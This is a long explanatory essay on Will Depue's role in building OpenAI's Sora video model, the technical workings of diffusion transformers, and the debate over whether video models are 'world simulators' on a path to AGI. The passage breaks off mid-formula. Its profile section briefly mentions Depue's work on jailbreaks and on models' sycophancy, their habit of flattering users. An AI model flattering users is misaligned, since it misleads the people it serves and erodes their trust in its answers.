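# Will Depue's posts on Sora, video models and "world simulators" as a path to AGI

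## Will Depue's role at OpenAI and how Sora works

Will Depue (also written DePue) is a programmer and AI researcher who worked at OpenAI and helped build Sora, its text-to-video model. He is the fourth of thirteen authors on OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report released with Sora on 15 February 2024. Its thesis is that video models become simulators of the physical world when they are made large enough. On its *Sora* launch page, OpenAI calls that ability "an important milestone for achieving AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, though definitions vary. Fortune (2024) uses the term for general-purpose intelligence comparable to a human's, and uses artificial superintelligence (ASI) for anything beyond that.

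Depue's posts on Sora matter because he helped build it. OpenAI withheld the model's size and implementation details, so outsiders in early 2024 had little evidence beyond selected clips. His position also gave him a stake in how Sora was judged. He was one of thirteen authors of the Sora report, so not every statement in it can be attributed to him.

Depue had no background in video research. Born in 2003, he sold a start-up that analysed communities on the chat platform Discord, then dropped out of a computer science course at the University of Michigan. He learned how transformers (the neural networks behind ChatGPT) work by writing WebGPT, a program that runs GPT models in a web browser. He says on his web page that this took him less than two weeks, starting from nothing. According to *Meet the College Dropout Who Helped OpenAI Build Sora*, a 2024 profile in Analytics India Magazine,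 he had joined OpenAI through its residency programme eleven months earlier, so in 2023. He first worked there on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, and on measuring what models can do.

Depue next worked on Sora. He calls himself a core contributor and mentions working on video inpainting, which fills in missing parts of a clip. He then moved to post-training, where developers tune an already trained language model for use, and worked on o3, o4-mini, versions of 4o, and GPT-5. He is proudest of leading the response to sycophancy, the models' habit of flattering users. He also describes how o3 came to solve ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark that sceptics of AGI followed closely. A colleague added the plain-text puzzles to the training data, the score jumped to about 45%, and the finished model reached 88%, three points above the score people associated with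 AGI. When critics complained about the cost, Depue answered that progress comes from pushing top performance regardless of cost, and that efficiency follows. This view resembles the Sora report's optimism about scale.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (30 September 2025) lists Depue under research for the second model. OpenAI closed the Sora product in April 2026. After a long break, Depue returned to OpenAI to start a team with Troy and Eric Luhman, who both co-wrote the Sora report. Their project was a high-risk bet with, in Depue's words, "a very small, but significant, chance of leading to ASI". He does not say what the bet was on. He later left OpenAI after "nearly 3 years", which would be roughly 2026 if counted from 2023.

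### From video to tokens

Sora is a diffusion model, which means it makes a video by starting from something like television static and removing the noise over many steps. The network that removes the noise is a transformer. Bill Peebles, who later led the Sora team, had combined diffusion with a transformer before he joined OpenAI. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) covers only still images, but it is the best guide to Sora's components because it reports the kind of sizes and measurements that OpenAI withheld for Sora.

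The first step is compression. OpenAI trained one network, the encoder, to compress raw video in both space and time into a much smaller array of numbers, called latents. A second network, the decoder, turns latents back into pixels. Diffusion happens entirely on the latents because this takes less computation. In Peebles and Xie's setup, the encoder turns a 256 by 256 colour picture into a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each point, a forty-eighth of the original count. Their largest model needed 118.6 billion arithmetic operations for one pass through the network, against 1,120 billion for ADM, an earlier diffusion model that worked directly on pixels. *Generative Models* (2026), a survey, finds that nearly all large image and video generators now work on latents.

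Next, the system cuts the latent video into spacetime patches. Each patch covers a small area over a short stretch of time; Peebles describes it as a little cuboid in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. A patch becomes one token, the unit a transformer works on, much as a fragment of a word does in a language model. If the latent video has $F$ frames of height $H$ and width $W$, and each patch spans $p_t$ frames, $p_h$ rows and $p_w$ columns, the number of tokens is

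$$N = \frac{F}{p_t}\times\frac{H}{p_h}\times\frac{W}{p_w}.$$

OpenAI did not publish Sora's latent video or patch sizes, so these numbers are only illustrative. A latent video of 16 frames, each 32 by 32, split into patches of 1 by 2 by 2, gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 tokens. Doubling the video's height and width gives 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 tokens.

The amount of computation grows faster than the number of tokens. In the traditional version of the design, an operation called attention exchanges information between every pair of tokens, so four times as many tokens means sixteen times as many pairs, or about 268 million instead of 17 million. Attention is only part of the computation, so the total grows more slowly. When Peebles and Xie went from 256 to 1,024 tokens per image, the computation for one pass through their largest model grew by a factor of about 4.4.

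Patches also let the model handle videos of different lengths and shapes. A still image is a video one frame long, and a wide clip is a wider grid of patches. Earlier systems typically trimmed and cropped videos to a standard size, whereas OpenAI trained Sora on videos at their native sizes. A comparison model that OpenAI trained on square crops sometimes generated videos with the subject only partly in view.

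### What the training rewards

Training needs pairs of clean and corrupted video, and the corrupting is easy. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that most later work follows. Let $x_0$ be the clean latent video and $\epsilon$ an array of random Gaussian noise of the same shape. The noised video at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

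where $\bar\alpha_t$ runs from nearly 1 (almost clean) down to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, for instance, the mixture holds the video at half strength and the noise at about 0.87. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture, the step number and, in a text-to-video model, a caption $c$. Its output is an estimate of the noise, and the standard loss is the squared error of that estimate:

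$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,c,t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right].$$

Training picks a captioned video, a noise level and a fresh draw of noise at random, mixes the noise into the video at that level, and measures how far the network's estimate of the noise is from the noise that was added. It then adjusts the network to reduce the average distance. The loss measures only how well the network separates noise from video, number by number.

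The Sora report puts it slightly differently. There OpenAI says that Sora learns to predict the original "clean" patches, while Peebles told Sequoia Capital that such networks predict the noise. The conflict is mostly one of wording. Anyone who has $x_t$ and an estimate of the noise can solve the mixing formula for $x_0$, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats the two targets as equivalent. A little algebra gives the relation between the errors, with hats for estimates:

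$$\lVert x_0-\hat{x}_0\rVert^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}\,\lVert \epsilon-\hat\epsilon\rVert^2.$$

So the two versions differ in how much weight each noise level gets, which can matter a good deal in practice. Ho and colleagues got worse pictures in early experiments when they predicted the clean image. They also got better results with the plain loss above than with the weighted one derived from the theory. On a standard set of small photographs, the plain loss cut the FID, a measure of how far generated pictures depart statistically from real ones, from 13.51 to 3.17. They attribute this to the plain loss putting relatively less weight on nearly clean images, so that training focuses more on the harder, noisier ones.

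When the noise is light, the network can do well by smoothing local texture. Heavy noise leaves little detail in the input, so the best estimate depends more on what videos with that caption usually contain. Knowledge of the world might help in these harder cases. Suppose a ball crosses the frame and noise hides the middle of its flight. Placing the ball on a plausible arc between the two visible ends will, on average, give a lower error than placing it anywhere else.

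But the loss has no term for objects, gravity or depth. It sums squared errors over every number in the latent video with equal weight, so a broken glass that reassembles itself adds no more to the loss than a numerically equal error in the wallpaper behind it. Any physics the network learns is therefore a by-product of fitting the training videos. Training will also teach it any regularity that merely accompanies physics in those videos, and the loss by itself does not distinguish the two.

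### The transformer and its scaling

The architecture does not build in physics either. Before 2022 nearly all diffusion models used a U-Net, a network built from convolutions, which process small neighbourhoods of an image and so assume that nearby pixels are related. Peebles and Xie replaced it with a nearly standard transformer and got better images. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, states that the diffusion transformer has no explicit spatial bias and learns all spatial structure from data. OpenAI likewise says that Sora has no explicit bias for 3D or objects.

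Peebles nonetheless told Sequoia Capital that diffusion transformers are "a really powerful inductive bias for video", meaning a built-in tendency that suits video. Both statements can be true. Sora has no built-in concept of an object, but attention directly connects every moment of a clip to every other. That should make it easier for the model to learn that a man who walks behind a pillar comes out in the same coat.

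The transformer was attractive because it improved predictably with more computation. Peebles and Xie trained twelve models, in four network sizes and three patch sizes, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Models that used more computation per pass had better FID, whether the computation came from a bigger network or from smaller patches, even though smaller patches leave the number of parameters almost unchanged. More computation while generating an image did not make up for a smaller network. Their second-largest model, run for 1,000 denoising steps, used about five times the computation of the largest run for 128 steps and still scored worse (25.9 against 23.7). FID measures only the look of single images, so these results don't show whether a model can make a cup fall when someone lets go of it.

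### Captions and generation

Peebles and Xie's networks took a category label, such as a breed of dog. Sora takes text, and good text about videos is scarce, so OpenAI trained a separate model to write detailed captions and used it to caption the whole training set. When a user types a short prompt, a GPT model first expands it into a long one that resembles those captions. OpenAI did not say how the caption enters the network. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes two common methods in image models: the image tokens draw on the text through a separate attention layer, or the text and image tokens go through attention together.

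A further trick strengthens the caption's hold. The network makes one noise estimate with the caption and one with an empty caption, $\varnothing$, and the sampler then exaggerates the difference by a factor $s$ greater than 1:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

Peebles and Xie used class labels instead of captions, and a guidance scale of $s = 1.5$ improved their best model's FID from 9.62 to 2.27. OpenAI did not disclose whether Sora used classifier-free guidance.

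To generate a video, Sora fills a grid of the desired size with pure noise, has the transformer estimate the noise, removes some of it, and repeats. Finally, the decoder turns the result into pixels. Sora generates all the frames of a clip together, whereas a video game's physics engine computes each moment from the one before. The end of a Sora clip can therefore shape its beginning, and two of Depue's own samples make use of this. For one, he fixed the same piece of a mountain-biking video at both the start and the end, so Sora had to fill the gap in a way that made a perfect loop. For the other, he used SDEdit, which partly noises an existing video and restores it under a new prompt, to move a car from a mountain road into a jungle while keeping its motion the same.

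### World simulators and world models

"World simulator" is OpenAI's term for a model whose generated video follows how real scenes behave over time. A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what happens next, in many definitions as a result of its own actions. Anyone can check whether a model is a world simulator by watching enough clips, but good clips are only indirect evidence that the network contains a world model. Peebles uses the terms interchangeably when he tells Sequoia Capital that a world model "or a world simulator" is easier to picture with video than with text. The method OpenAI described in 2024 did not include the actions that the stricter definition requires. A user could give Sora a caption, an image or an existing video and get back a finished clip, but could not push an object in the scene and have the rest of the video respond.

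## What Depue and the Sora team claimed

Depue's posts about Sora are hard to find today, so his web page is the most reliable record of what he has said about it. On the page, he refers readers to the Sora report for an explanation and shows clips he made. He made versions of the mountain-road video set in a jungle and in a desert like Joshua Tree, as well as versions in pixel art and in a medieval style. He writes that the edits keep "the core movement and physics the same". For another clip, he gave Sora an image from DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image model, as the first frame and had it generate the rest.

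That modest remark about physics is the closest Depue comes on the page to the world-simulator claim. SDEdit carries over much of the original video's motion by design, though Sora also generated the original and so had to produce the motion at some point. Depue does not connect Sora with AGI anywhere on the page. An earlier version, from when he listed his job as "Video Generation @ OpenAI", has the same clips and no larger claim.

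Depue thinks that in AI generally, performance comes first and efficiency later. His examples are GPT-3 and GPT-4, which were enormously expensive when new. Two years later, he says, an equally powerful model could run on a laptop. If the same holds for video, the high cost of a Sora clip is a poor guide to where the technology is going. But making video cheaper doesn't by itself improve its physics. And o3's jump on ARC-AGI began with extra training puzzles, a more targeted change than making everything bigger.

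The larger argument belongs to the Sora team, and Depue shares in it as a co-author of the report. It has four steps:

1. A model cannot predict video well unless it keeps track of objects, depth and motion.
2. With enough scale, this ability appears without anyone programming it.
3. More scale will turn video models into general simulators of the world.
4. Such a simulator is a milestone on the way to AGI.

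OpenAI mostly took the opening premise, about prediction, for granted, and Jim Fan, an outsider, stated it more plainly. The Sora report argues for emergence through scale and for the general simulator. The launch page mentions AGI, but the report does not. Of the four claims, only the one about emergence rests on OpenAI's observations, and only partly. The premise about prediction is an inference, and the claims about the general simulator and its importance for AGI are extrapolations.

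### Why predicting video might require a model of the scene

Fan, an AI researcher at Nvidia, wrote on X that anyone who took Sora for a creative toy should think again, because it was "a data-driven physics engine" (reprinted in Envisioning's *The Simulation Issue*). A video game's physics engine is the code that calculates how things fall and collide, using rules that programmers wrote. Fan thought Sora had acquired something equivalent through training. *OpenAI Sora*, a 2024 essay from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes his longer explanation that Sora learns the engine "implicitly in the neural parameters" by adjusting them to fit massive amounts of video.

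Fan's example was a clip OpenAI made from a prompt about two pirate ships battling inside a cup of coffee. Nobody has filmed such a battle, so Sora can't have copied the whole scene from its training data. It had to combine what it had learned about ships with what it had learned about liquid in a cup.

For example, when a camera moves down a street, nearby lamp posts cross the frame quickly and distant buildings slowly. A network could memorise this pattern separately for streets, forests and kitchens, but a single rule connecting distance with apparent speed would cover all of them and use less capacity, so training on varied video should favour the rule. This is a reason to expect some representation of depth, but it doesn't prove that the network has one, since a collection of rough shortcuts might fit most footage nearly as well.

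Some of Sora's defenders did not mind if it relied on shortcuts. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Sora What* (2024), a round-up of reactions to the launch, includes the point that people also rely on "folk physics", meaning rules of thumb about how things behave. Another commenter argued that with enough data and compute, a robot's folk physics would become real physics, at least for whatever the robot can observe, because its model could compare its predictions from each frame of real footage with what happened next.

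This argument assumes that the model predicts forward in time, but Sora works on all the frames of a clip together. A post on X, which Backlist (2026) ranked among the day's best on 2 June 2026, attributes the weak physics of Sora-like models to this kind of training. The post is about compositional physics, an understanding made of parts that the model can recombine in new situations, as language models do with the meanings of words. It says that every attempt so far "heavily leaks information from the future".

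A language model predicts the next word from the earlier ones alone. Sora's network also receives a noisy copy of the later frames, and filling in the middle of a ball's arc is easier than predicting where the ball will land. The later frames help less when heavy noise hides them as well as the earlier ones. Still, part of the task is filling gaps, which weakens the claim that good video prediction requires physics.

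In one demonstration, OpenAI extended a segment of a generated video backward three times, producing three clips with different beginnings and the same ending. A game's physics engine could not do this, because it calculates what happens next. Sora seems instead to have learned which whole clips are plausible, which may well include a lot of knowledge about causes.

### What OpenAI observed in Sora

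The Sora report's evidence consists of clips, and OpenAI describes its evaluation as qualitative. In the only comparison that deals directly with scale, OpenAI generated samples from the same inputs and random seeds at different amounts of training compute. Each version starts from the same noise when the seed is fixed, so a better clip is less likely to be due to luck. OpenAI says quality "improves markedly" as compute increases.

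This is good evidence that more training made Sora's videos look better. It is weaker evidence about physics, because OpenAI did not report for each level of compute how often, say, a dog that walks behind a wall comes out again. That count would have tested fairly directly whether object permanence comes from scale.

OpenAI instead described four abilities of the finished model:

- 3D consistency: when the camera moves or turns, people and objects move through the scene as they would in three-dimensional space.
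- Object permanence and coherence: people, animals and objects can survive being hidden or leaving the frame, and a character can keep the same appearance across several shots.
- Lasting effects of actions: a painter's new strokes stay on the canvas, and a man leaves bite marks in a burger.
- Digital worlds: if the caption mentions Minecraft, Sora generates the game's world and also a player moving through it.

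Tim Brooks, the first author of the Sora report, made the strongest statement about the 3D results. He told Wired that 3D geometry "entirely emerged from seeing a lot of data", as Victor Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Says Its New AI Can Simulate Worlds*. The claim is plausible, and it fits the clips better than the claims about physics do, because moving-camera footage always contains evidence about depth, while most footage doesn't show glass breaking.

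Object permanence is harder to interpret. OpenAI says Sora manages it "often, though not always". If a man walks behind a pillar, the model can give him the same coat when he reappears by doing little more than copying it from earlier frames. It would be better evidence that the model keeps track of him while he is hidden if he came out on the correct side, at the moment his walking speed implies. OpenAI's description does not distinguish between these two abilities.

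The painter and burger examples are more demanding because the object has to change and then stay changed. OpenAI says only that Sora can "sometimes" do this, and a few paragraphs later it also lists eating food among the model's failures, since the food does not always change as it should. This suggests that Sora had learned that bites usually leave marks but did not apply this reliably.

In the Minecraft clips, Sora controls the player with what OpenAI calls a basic policy, a rule for choosing actions, while rendering the game around it. OpenAI describes the ability as zero-shot, meaning that the prompt was enough to elicit it. But Sora was presumably trained on a good deal of Minecraft footage, since it could connect the word in the caption to the game. Nobody can play the result, because the player's moves are part of the generated video. OpenAI reported no check of the clips against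 the real game's rules, which are exact and would have made for an unusually clean test.

OpenAI acknowledged that Sora "does not accurately model the physics of many basic interactions", giving glass shattering as an example. It also reported that long clips become incoherent and that objects appear out of nowhere. These two failures matter more for the argument than the glass. Shattering is complicated and fairly rare on film, so more data might fix it. But an object appearing out of nowhere violates the object permanence that OpenAI lists among Sora's abilities.

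OpenAI concludes that the abilities are "purely phenomena of scale". Its own report gives some reason to doubt "purely", since OpenAI also found that detailed captions improved the overall quality of the videos and that training at native sizes improved framing, neither of which is a matter of scale. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had "pressed the scaling button super hard", but he also presumed it had made other important innovations it wasn't talking about. OpenAI kept the model's size and implementation secret, so outsiders couldn't separate the contribution of scale from that of other changes.

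Fan thought OpenAI might have trained Sora partly on clips rendered in Unreal Engine 5, a widely used game engine. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Raphaël Millière considered this likely but wanted more research, while the AI researcher Sherjil Ozair dismissed the idea that Sora needed a game engine to learn movement, arguing that movement is easy to learn. If Fan was right, Sora's grasp of space would still have emerged in training, but partly from clips whose physics programmers had written by hand.

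### From GPT-1 to a general simulator

The argument that these clips are a step towards a general simulator relies mainly on an analogy with language models. In a talk at AGI House, Brooks and Peebles called Sora "the GPT-1 of video", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is the "GPT-1 of video" with plans to scale*. GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, was a 2018 basic research project with limited abilities. Its much larger successors could do things that nobody had programmed into them, and Brooks and Peebles expected video models to develop in the same way.

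Nat Friedman, an investor and former chief executive of GitHub, heard much the same when he interviewed Sora's creators on stage. According to his account in Marginal Revolution's *Nat Friedman discusses Sora, and image wisdom*, they told him that Sora had used little data and compute, roughly on the scale of GPT-1, and that simply scaling it up should bring "absolutely dramatic improvement". They also pointed out that the internet holds far more video than text.

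The amount of video is important because one could object that most of it teaches very little. An hour of traffic takes up vastly more storage than a physics textbook. Peebles accepted the premise when he spoke to Sequoia Capital in 2025: video has less intelligence per bit than text, but there is so much more of it that the total is greater. In symbols, let $b$ be how much a model can learn from one bit of data and $N$ the number of bits. Video then has more to teach than text if

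$$b_{\text{video}}\,N_{\text{video}} > b_{\text{text}}\,N_{\text{text}}.$$

If text were a thousand times denser, for example, we would need more than a thousand times as much video. Nobody has a good way to measure $b$, and it probably isn't constant, since the millionth clip of a dog on a beach adds less than the first. The sum also treats everything a model learns as interchangeable, but video is probably better for learning how cloth folds and text is probably better for learning how to prove a theorem, however many bits there are of each.

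The Sora report states its forecast more firmly in some places than in others. In the abstract, OpenAI writes that its results "suggest" that scaling is a promising path to general-purpose simulators of the physical world. In the last paragraph, OpenAI says it believes Sora's abilities "demonstrate" that scaling is a promising path to "capable" simulators of both the physical and digital worlds. Calling scaling a promising path commits OpenAI to little in either case. OpenAI did not say how much compute a model would need to show glass breaking correctly, so a later model that still got it wrong would not have refuted the forecast.

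OpenAI launched Sora 2, the next test of the forecast, in September 2025. The company repeated that the first Sora had been video's GPT-1 moment and that object permanence had emerged from scaling up pre-training compute. Peebles now spoke of a "GPT-3.5 moment", after the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Language models took more than four years to get from GPT-1 to GPT-3.5, and on this account video took nineteen months. These labels are judgements of how well the models worked, though, not measurements. In explaining how to make progress, OpenAI had emphasised scale almost exclusively in 2024, but it now described mastering both pre-training and post-training on large-scale video data as a major milestone.

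OpenAI's most interesting claim for Sora 2 is that it can model failure. OpenAI called earlier video models "overoptimistic" because they would bend reality to deliver what the prompt asked for. If a basketball player missed a shot, the ball might teleport to the hoop, whereas in Sora 2 it rebounds off the backboard. This is an improvement for a simulator, because a robot that practised in a world where every shot goes in would learn nothing about aiming.

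OpenAI also said that Sora 2's mistakes frequently appear to be those of an "internal agent" that the model is implicitly simulating. On this view, when a generated gymnast falls over, the gymnast has made a mistake but the physics is correct. A fall that obeys gravity fits this claim, while a gymnast growing a third arm would count against it. A realistic rebound after a missed basketball shot doesn't show whether Sora 2 represents a player who was trying to score, because a model that had merely seen many missed shots would also make the ball bounce back. OpenAI gave examples but no count of how often each kind of mistake occurs, and it conceded that the model was still imperfect.

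### From a simulator to AGI

OpenAI's sentence about AGI is more cautious than it looks. OpenAI called Sora a foundation for models that will be able to understand and simulate the real world. It described that ability as a milestone toward AGI, but did not say that Sora had reached it. OpenAI also did not explain why simulation should matter so much for AGI, but the team's statements suggest two different reasons.

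One argument is that a good enough simulator would have to simulate people. The Sora report describes simulating the "objects, animals and people" in a world, and Sora's creators took this quite literally when they spoke with Friedman. They suggested that someone might ask for a video of him and his two fellow podcasters discussing a subject and see where the conversation went. To get such a video right, a model would need to predict what three informed people would say to each other, which takes a good deal of general intelligence. By the same logic, a convincing video of a mathematician at a blackboard would need to contain correct mathematics.

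This is hard to fault as a description of a perfect simulator, but it is very speculative as a forecast about video models. The first Sora generated clips of people walking, painting and eating, and what it learned about bite marks is no evidence that more scale would teach it to argue. Sora 2 added synchronised dialogue, which at least made conversations possible. But a language model can already learn what people say from text, without rendering their faces, so anyone defending video models has to explain what the pictures add.

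By Friedman's account, he asked Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, for his "most unhinged research idea". Karpathy tentatively suggested that image and video models might form better world models than text models do, since a picture of someone fixing a carburettor contains so much detail. He proposed training a model on pictures of web pages and having it answer questions by producing a picture of a page.

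The other reason appeared in the Sora 2 announcement, where OpenAI said that world simulators would be critical for training AI models that deeply understand the physical world. On this view, the intelligent system may be a separate model that trains inside the simulator. The simulator itself would not need to reason, but its physics would need to be more accurate, because the other model would learn any errors. It would also have to respond to actions, which the first Sora's finished clips could not do.

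Stephen Balaban, co-founder of the cloud-computing company Lambda, went further than OpenAI. He saw Sora's improvement with more compute as the strongest evidence yet that simple scaling would lead to AGI, and thought AGI was only one or two orders of magnitude away. His company rents out the chips that such scaling needs. Mowshowitz, who reported this, disagreed and said Sora had not changed his view much.

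Friedman also said that Sora's creators saw media production as a side effect of building a world simulator. Peebles has since left OpenAI. According to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*, he and Katzenberg, a Hollywood producer, are planning a start-up that would train its own video models and try to win over filmmakers.

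## Why critics rejected the "world simulator" description

Three of the main critics of OpenAI's Sora report were the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the philosopher Raphaël Millière and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. They were responding to the report and the excitement around it, and none of them addressed Depue by name. Marcus also disputed David Friedberg's claim on the All-In podcast that Sora had "learned physics, on its own". None of them objected to the picture quality, which Marcus called spectacular. The critics also disagreed with each other on points that matter for the argument.

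### LeCun's case against predicting pixels

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, he recalls working on video prediction for at least a decade. Much like OpenAI, he hoped that a system trained to predict what happens next in a video would learn that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently. He chose video because "if we can do video, we can do everything". He agrees with OpenAI about what is worth predicting but disagrees about the method.

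In February 2024, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, wrote on X that modelling the world for action by generating pixels was "wasteful and doomed to failure", Landymore reports in *OpenAI's Video-Generating AI Is "Doomed to Failure," Says Meta's Top AI Scientist*. He saw nothing wrong with generating pixels to make videos, but called it "a losing proposition" as a way to understand how the world works. The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end* quotes a narrower claim, that pixel-level prediction is "a terrible idea" for training a world model for recognition or planning.

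His reasoning starts from a difference between text and video. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can give each possible next token a probability. Even a tiny grey picture, 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades, has $256^{4096}$ possible versions, a number almost ten thousand digits long, so no model can list a probability for each. Most of the detail in video is also unpredictable, such as how every leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a model that has to generate that detail spends capacity on it.

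Diffusion avoids part of this problem. A network trained with a squared-error loss to make a single best guess will output the average of the possible futures, so a ball that might bounce left or right becomes a faint smear on both sides. Sora starts from different noise each time and refines it over many steps into one outcome, without having to calculate the probability of each possible outcome. Diffusion does not answer the objection that predicting pixels is wasteful. Sora works on compressed latents instead of pixels, but a decoder has to be able to restore the picture from them, so they presumably still contain a good deal of information about the leaves.

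LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Let $x$ be the visible part of a clip and $y$ a part that the trainers hide. An encoder $E$ turns each into a representation, which is a list of numbers, and a predictor $P$ tries to get from one to the other. In simplified form the loss is

$$L_{\text{JEPA}} = \lVert P(E(x)) - E(y) \rVert.$$

A generative model would have to reconstruct $y$ itself. In a JEPA, the error is a distance between representations, so if nothing in $x$ helps to predict the leaves, the encoder can leave them out without increasing the error. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which can be used to predict a gas's pressure without knowing the positions and velocities of individual molecules.

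The loss in this formula is zero if the encoder outputs the same numbers for every clip, because the predictor is then always right. Researchers call this collapse, and a JEPA needs an extra mechanism to prevent it. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026), for example, constrains the representations to follow a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction, which a constant output can't do.

Meta announced V-JEPA, the video version of JEPA, in the same week as Sora. The best evidence for it came a year later from IntPhys, a test made up of matched clips of possible and impossible events. Researchers check whether the impossible clip produces more "surprise", measured as the gap between the representation the model predicted and the one it got. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), V-JEPA was nearly 98% accurate, while a well-known model that predicts pixels did only a little better than chance.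 The Decoder reports that 128 hours of video were enough for V-JEPA to pick up basic physical concepts. These results support LeCun's position, though spotting impossible events is a different task from generating video of possible ones.

LeCun also requires a world model to predict the results of actions. In symbols,

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $a_t$ is an action. With such a function, a robot can try out sequences of actions in its model and choose the one that ends closest to its goal. The Sora of 2024 had no place for $a_t$. Motamed (2026), in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles*, gives a related argument about learning: a model that only watches can't see what an intervention would change, as a child playing with toys can, which makes telling causation from correlation "nearly impossible". A video model sees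 umbrellas open when it rains, but it can't close one to find out whether the rain stops.

A defender might not give this argument full weight, because videos are full of other people's interventions, such as dropping, pushing or closing something.

V-JEPA's successor also learned mostly from observation. Meta trained it on over a million hours of internet video, then adapted it for planning with less than 62 hours of robot footage.

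Video generators can also respond to a user's actions. MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, an interview with the MIT researcher Vincent Sitzmann, describes a method that combines diffusion with the step-by-step generation of a language model. A start-up used it to build Oasis, a version of Minecraft that people can play inside a video model, unlike Sora's Minecraft clips. According to the interview, "No one wrote a single line of code for this world". The lack of actions was therefore a limit of Sora in 2024, not of video generation in general.

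LeCun, who now chairs the company AMI Labs, has not changed his mind. He told Manyika that cutting video into small squares and treating them like words "doesn't work that well". Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), a September report on his talk at the computer vision conference ECCV, calls "predicting pixels" a false problem in its headline. JEPAs have meanwhile become better at control. Balestriero reports that LeWAM raised success rates from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks involving physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. The baselines were earlier JEPAs, so we can't tell from these figures how a video generator would have done.

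### Marcus and the vanishing man

In *Sora's Surreal Physics*, published the day after the launch, Marcus based his argument on OpenAI's own clips. In one, a man in a tan shirt walks behind a man in a blue shirt, and when the camera pans around, the man in the tan shirt has disappeared. A chair in the same video floats and changes shape. In another clip, wolf pups appear and disappear. OpenAI had admitted to such failures, but it had also picked the clips, and the ones it left out were probably no better.

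Marcus argues that these errors show Sora models how the world looks rather than how it works. A physics engine keeps a list of objects and their locations, updates the list, and then draws the scene. A man who steps behind someone else stays on the list. In *No, Sora has not "learned physics"*, Marcus argues that Sora has no such list, so it generates a smooth sequence of images even when that sequence violates physics.

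Marcus expected many of these errors to persist with scaling. Men don't vanish in real footage, so he argued that Sora couldn't have learned the error from its data. He attributed it to how the system reconstructs a scene from what it has stored, compared it to the hallucinations of language models, and concluded that "More data won't solve that problem." He made a similar point about a clip of a monkey playing chess with a strange board and position. The board stays the same throughout, so the error doesn't come from prediction over time. Marcus granted that Sora had generalised to a scene that was probably rare in its training data, but said it had drawn "the wrong generalization".

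It is reasonable to infer that the error doesn't come from the data, but that doesn't mean more data won't help. Early language models also wrote ungrammatical sentences that were not in their training text, and larger models mostly stopped doing so. The Decoder reported that Brooks and Peebles compared Sora to GPT-1, which suggests that errors in an early, small model may shrink with scale.

Marcus has a stronger argument when he says that nobody can give a generative model a rule such as "don't eliminate objects" and guarantee that its output will follow it. Scaling may make errors rare without ruling them out, and how rare they need to be depends on the use. Suppose each second of video has an independent 1% chance of showing an object vanish. The chance that a minute of video contains no such error is $0.99^{60}$, or about 55%. A film-maker can discard the roughly 45% of minute-long clips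 that contain an error, but a robot that uses the simulator to plan may be unable to detect which clips are wrong.

When OpenAI released Sora to the public in December 2024, Marcus cited a review by the YouTuber Marques Brownlee as evidence that the problems remained. He concluded more broadly that the "John Locke hypothesis" of learning physics purely from sense data keeps failing. The review is weak evidence about scaling, because OpenAI presented the released version as a faster model, not a much larger one.

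LeCun can't accept Marcus's view of sense data, because it would be a problem for his own programme as well as OpenAI's. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) listed learning intuitive physics from video among the things he wants machines to do. V-JEPA's result on IntPhys supports him on this, since the model responded to violations of object permanence even though nobody had programmed the concept into it.

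The folk-physics defence offered by Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, is a poor excuse for the vanishing man. Marcus cites the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Renée Baillargeon for the finding that infants have some grasp of object permanence by four or five months, so folk physics includes the rule that Sora broke. The defence is fair for smaller errors that most viewers wouldn't notice, such as a ball that bounces slightly too high.

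Checking predictions against real footage may well improve a robot's folk physics, but the correction comes from the footage, not from Sora. It also covers only situations the robot can observe, so the robot's predictions could still be wrong in situations unlike any in the data.

### Copying a pattern or tracking an object

Millière took a position between the camps. In his view, Sora does not run simulations in the traditional sense, which would mean computing each state of a scene from the one before. It may still represent some physical properties, such as depth or speed, and use them to generate video. Watching its videos cannot settle whether it does, because a model that only imitates how those properties usually look could produce the same clip.

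A model could correctly show a ball rolling behind a box and coming out the other side by tracking the ball while it is out of sight. It could also do this by reproducing a pattern from thousands of training clips in which something passes behind something else and reappears about a second later.

The timing can separate the two. If the box is $w$ metres wide and the ball rolls at a steady $v$ metres per second, the front of the ball should reappear after

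$$t = \frac{w}{v}$$

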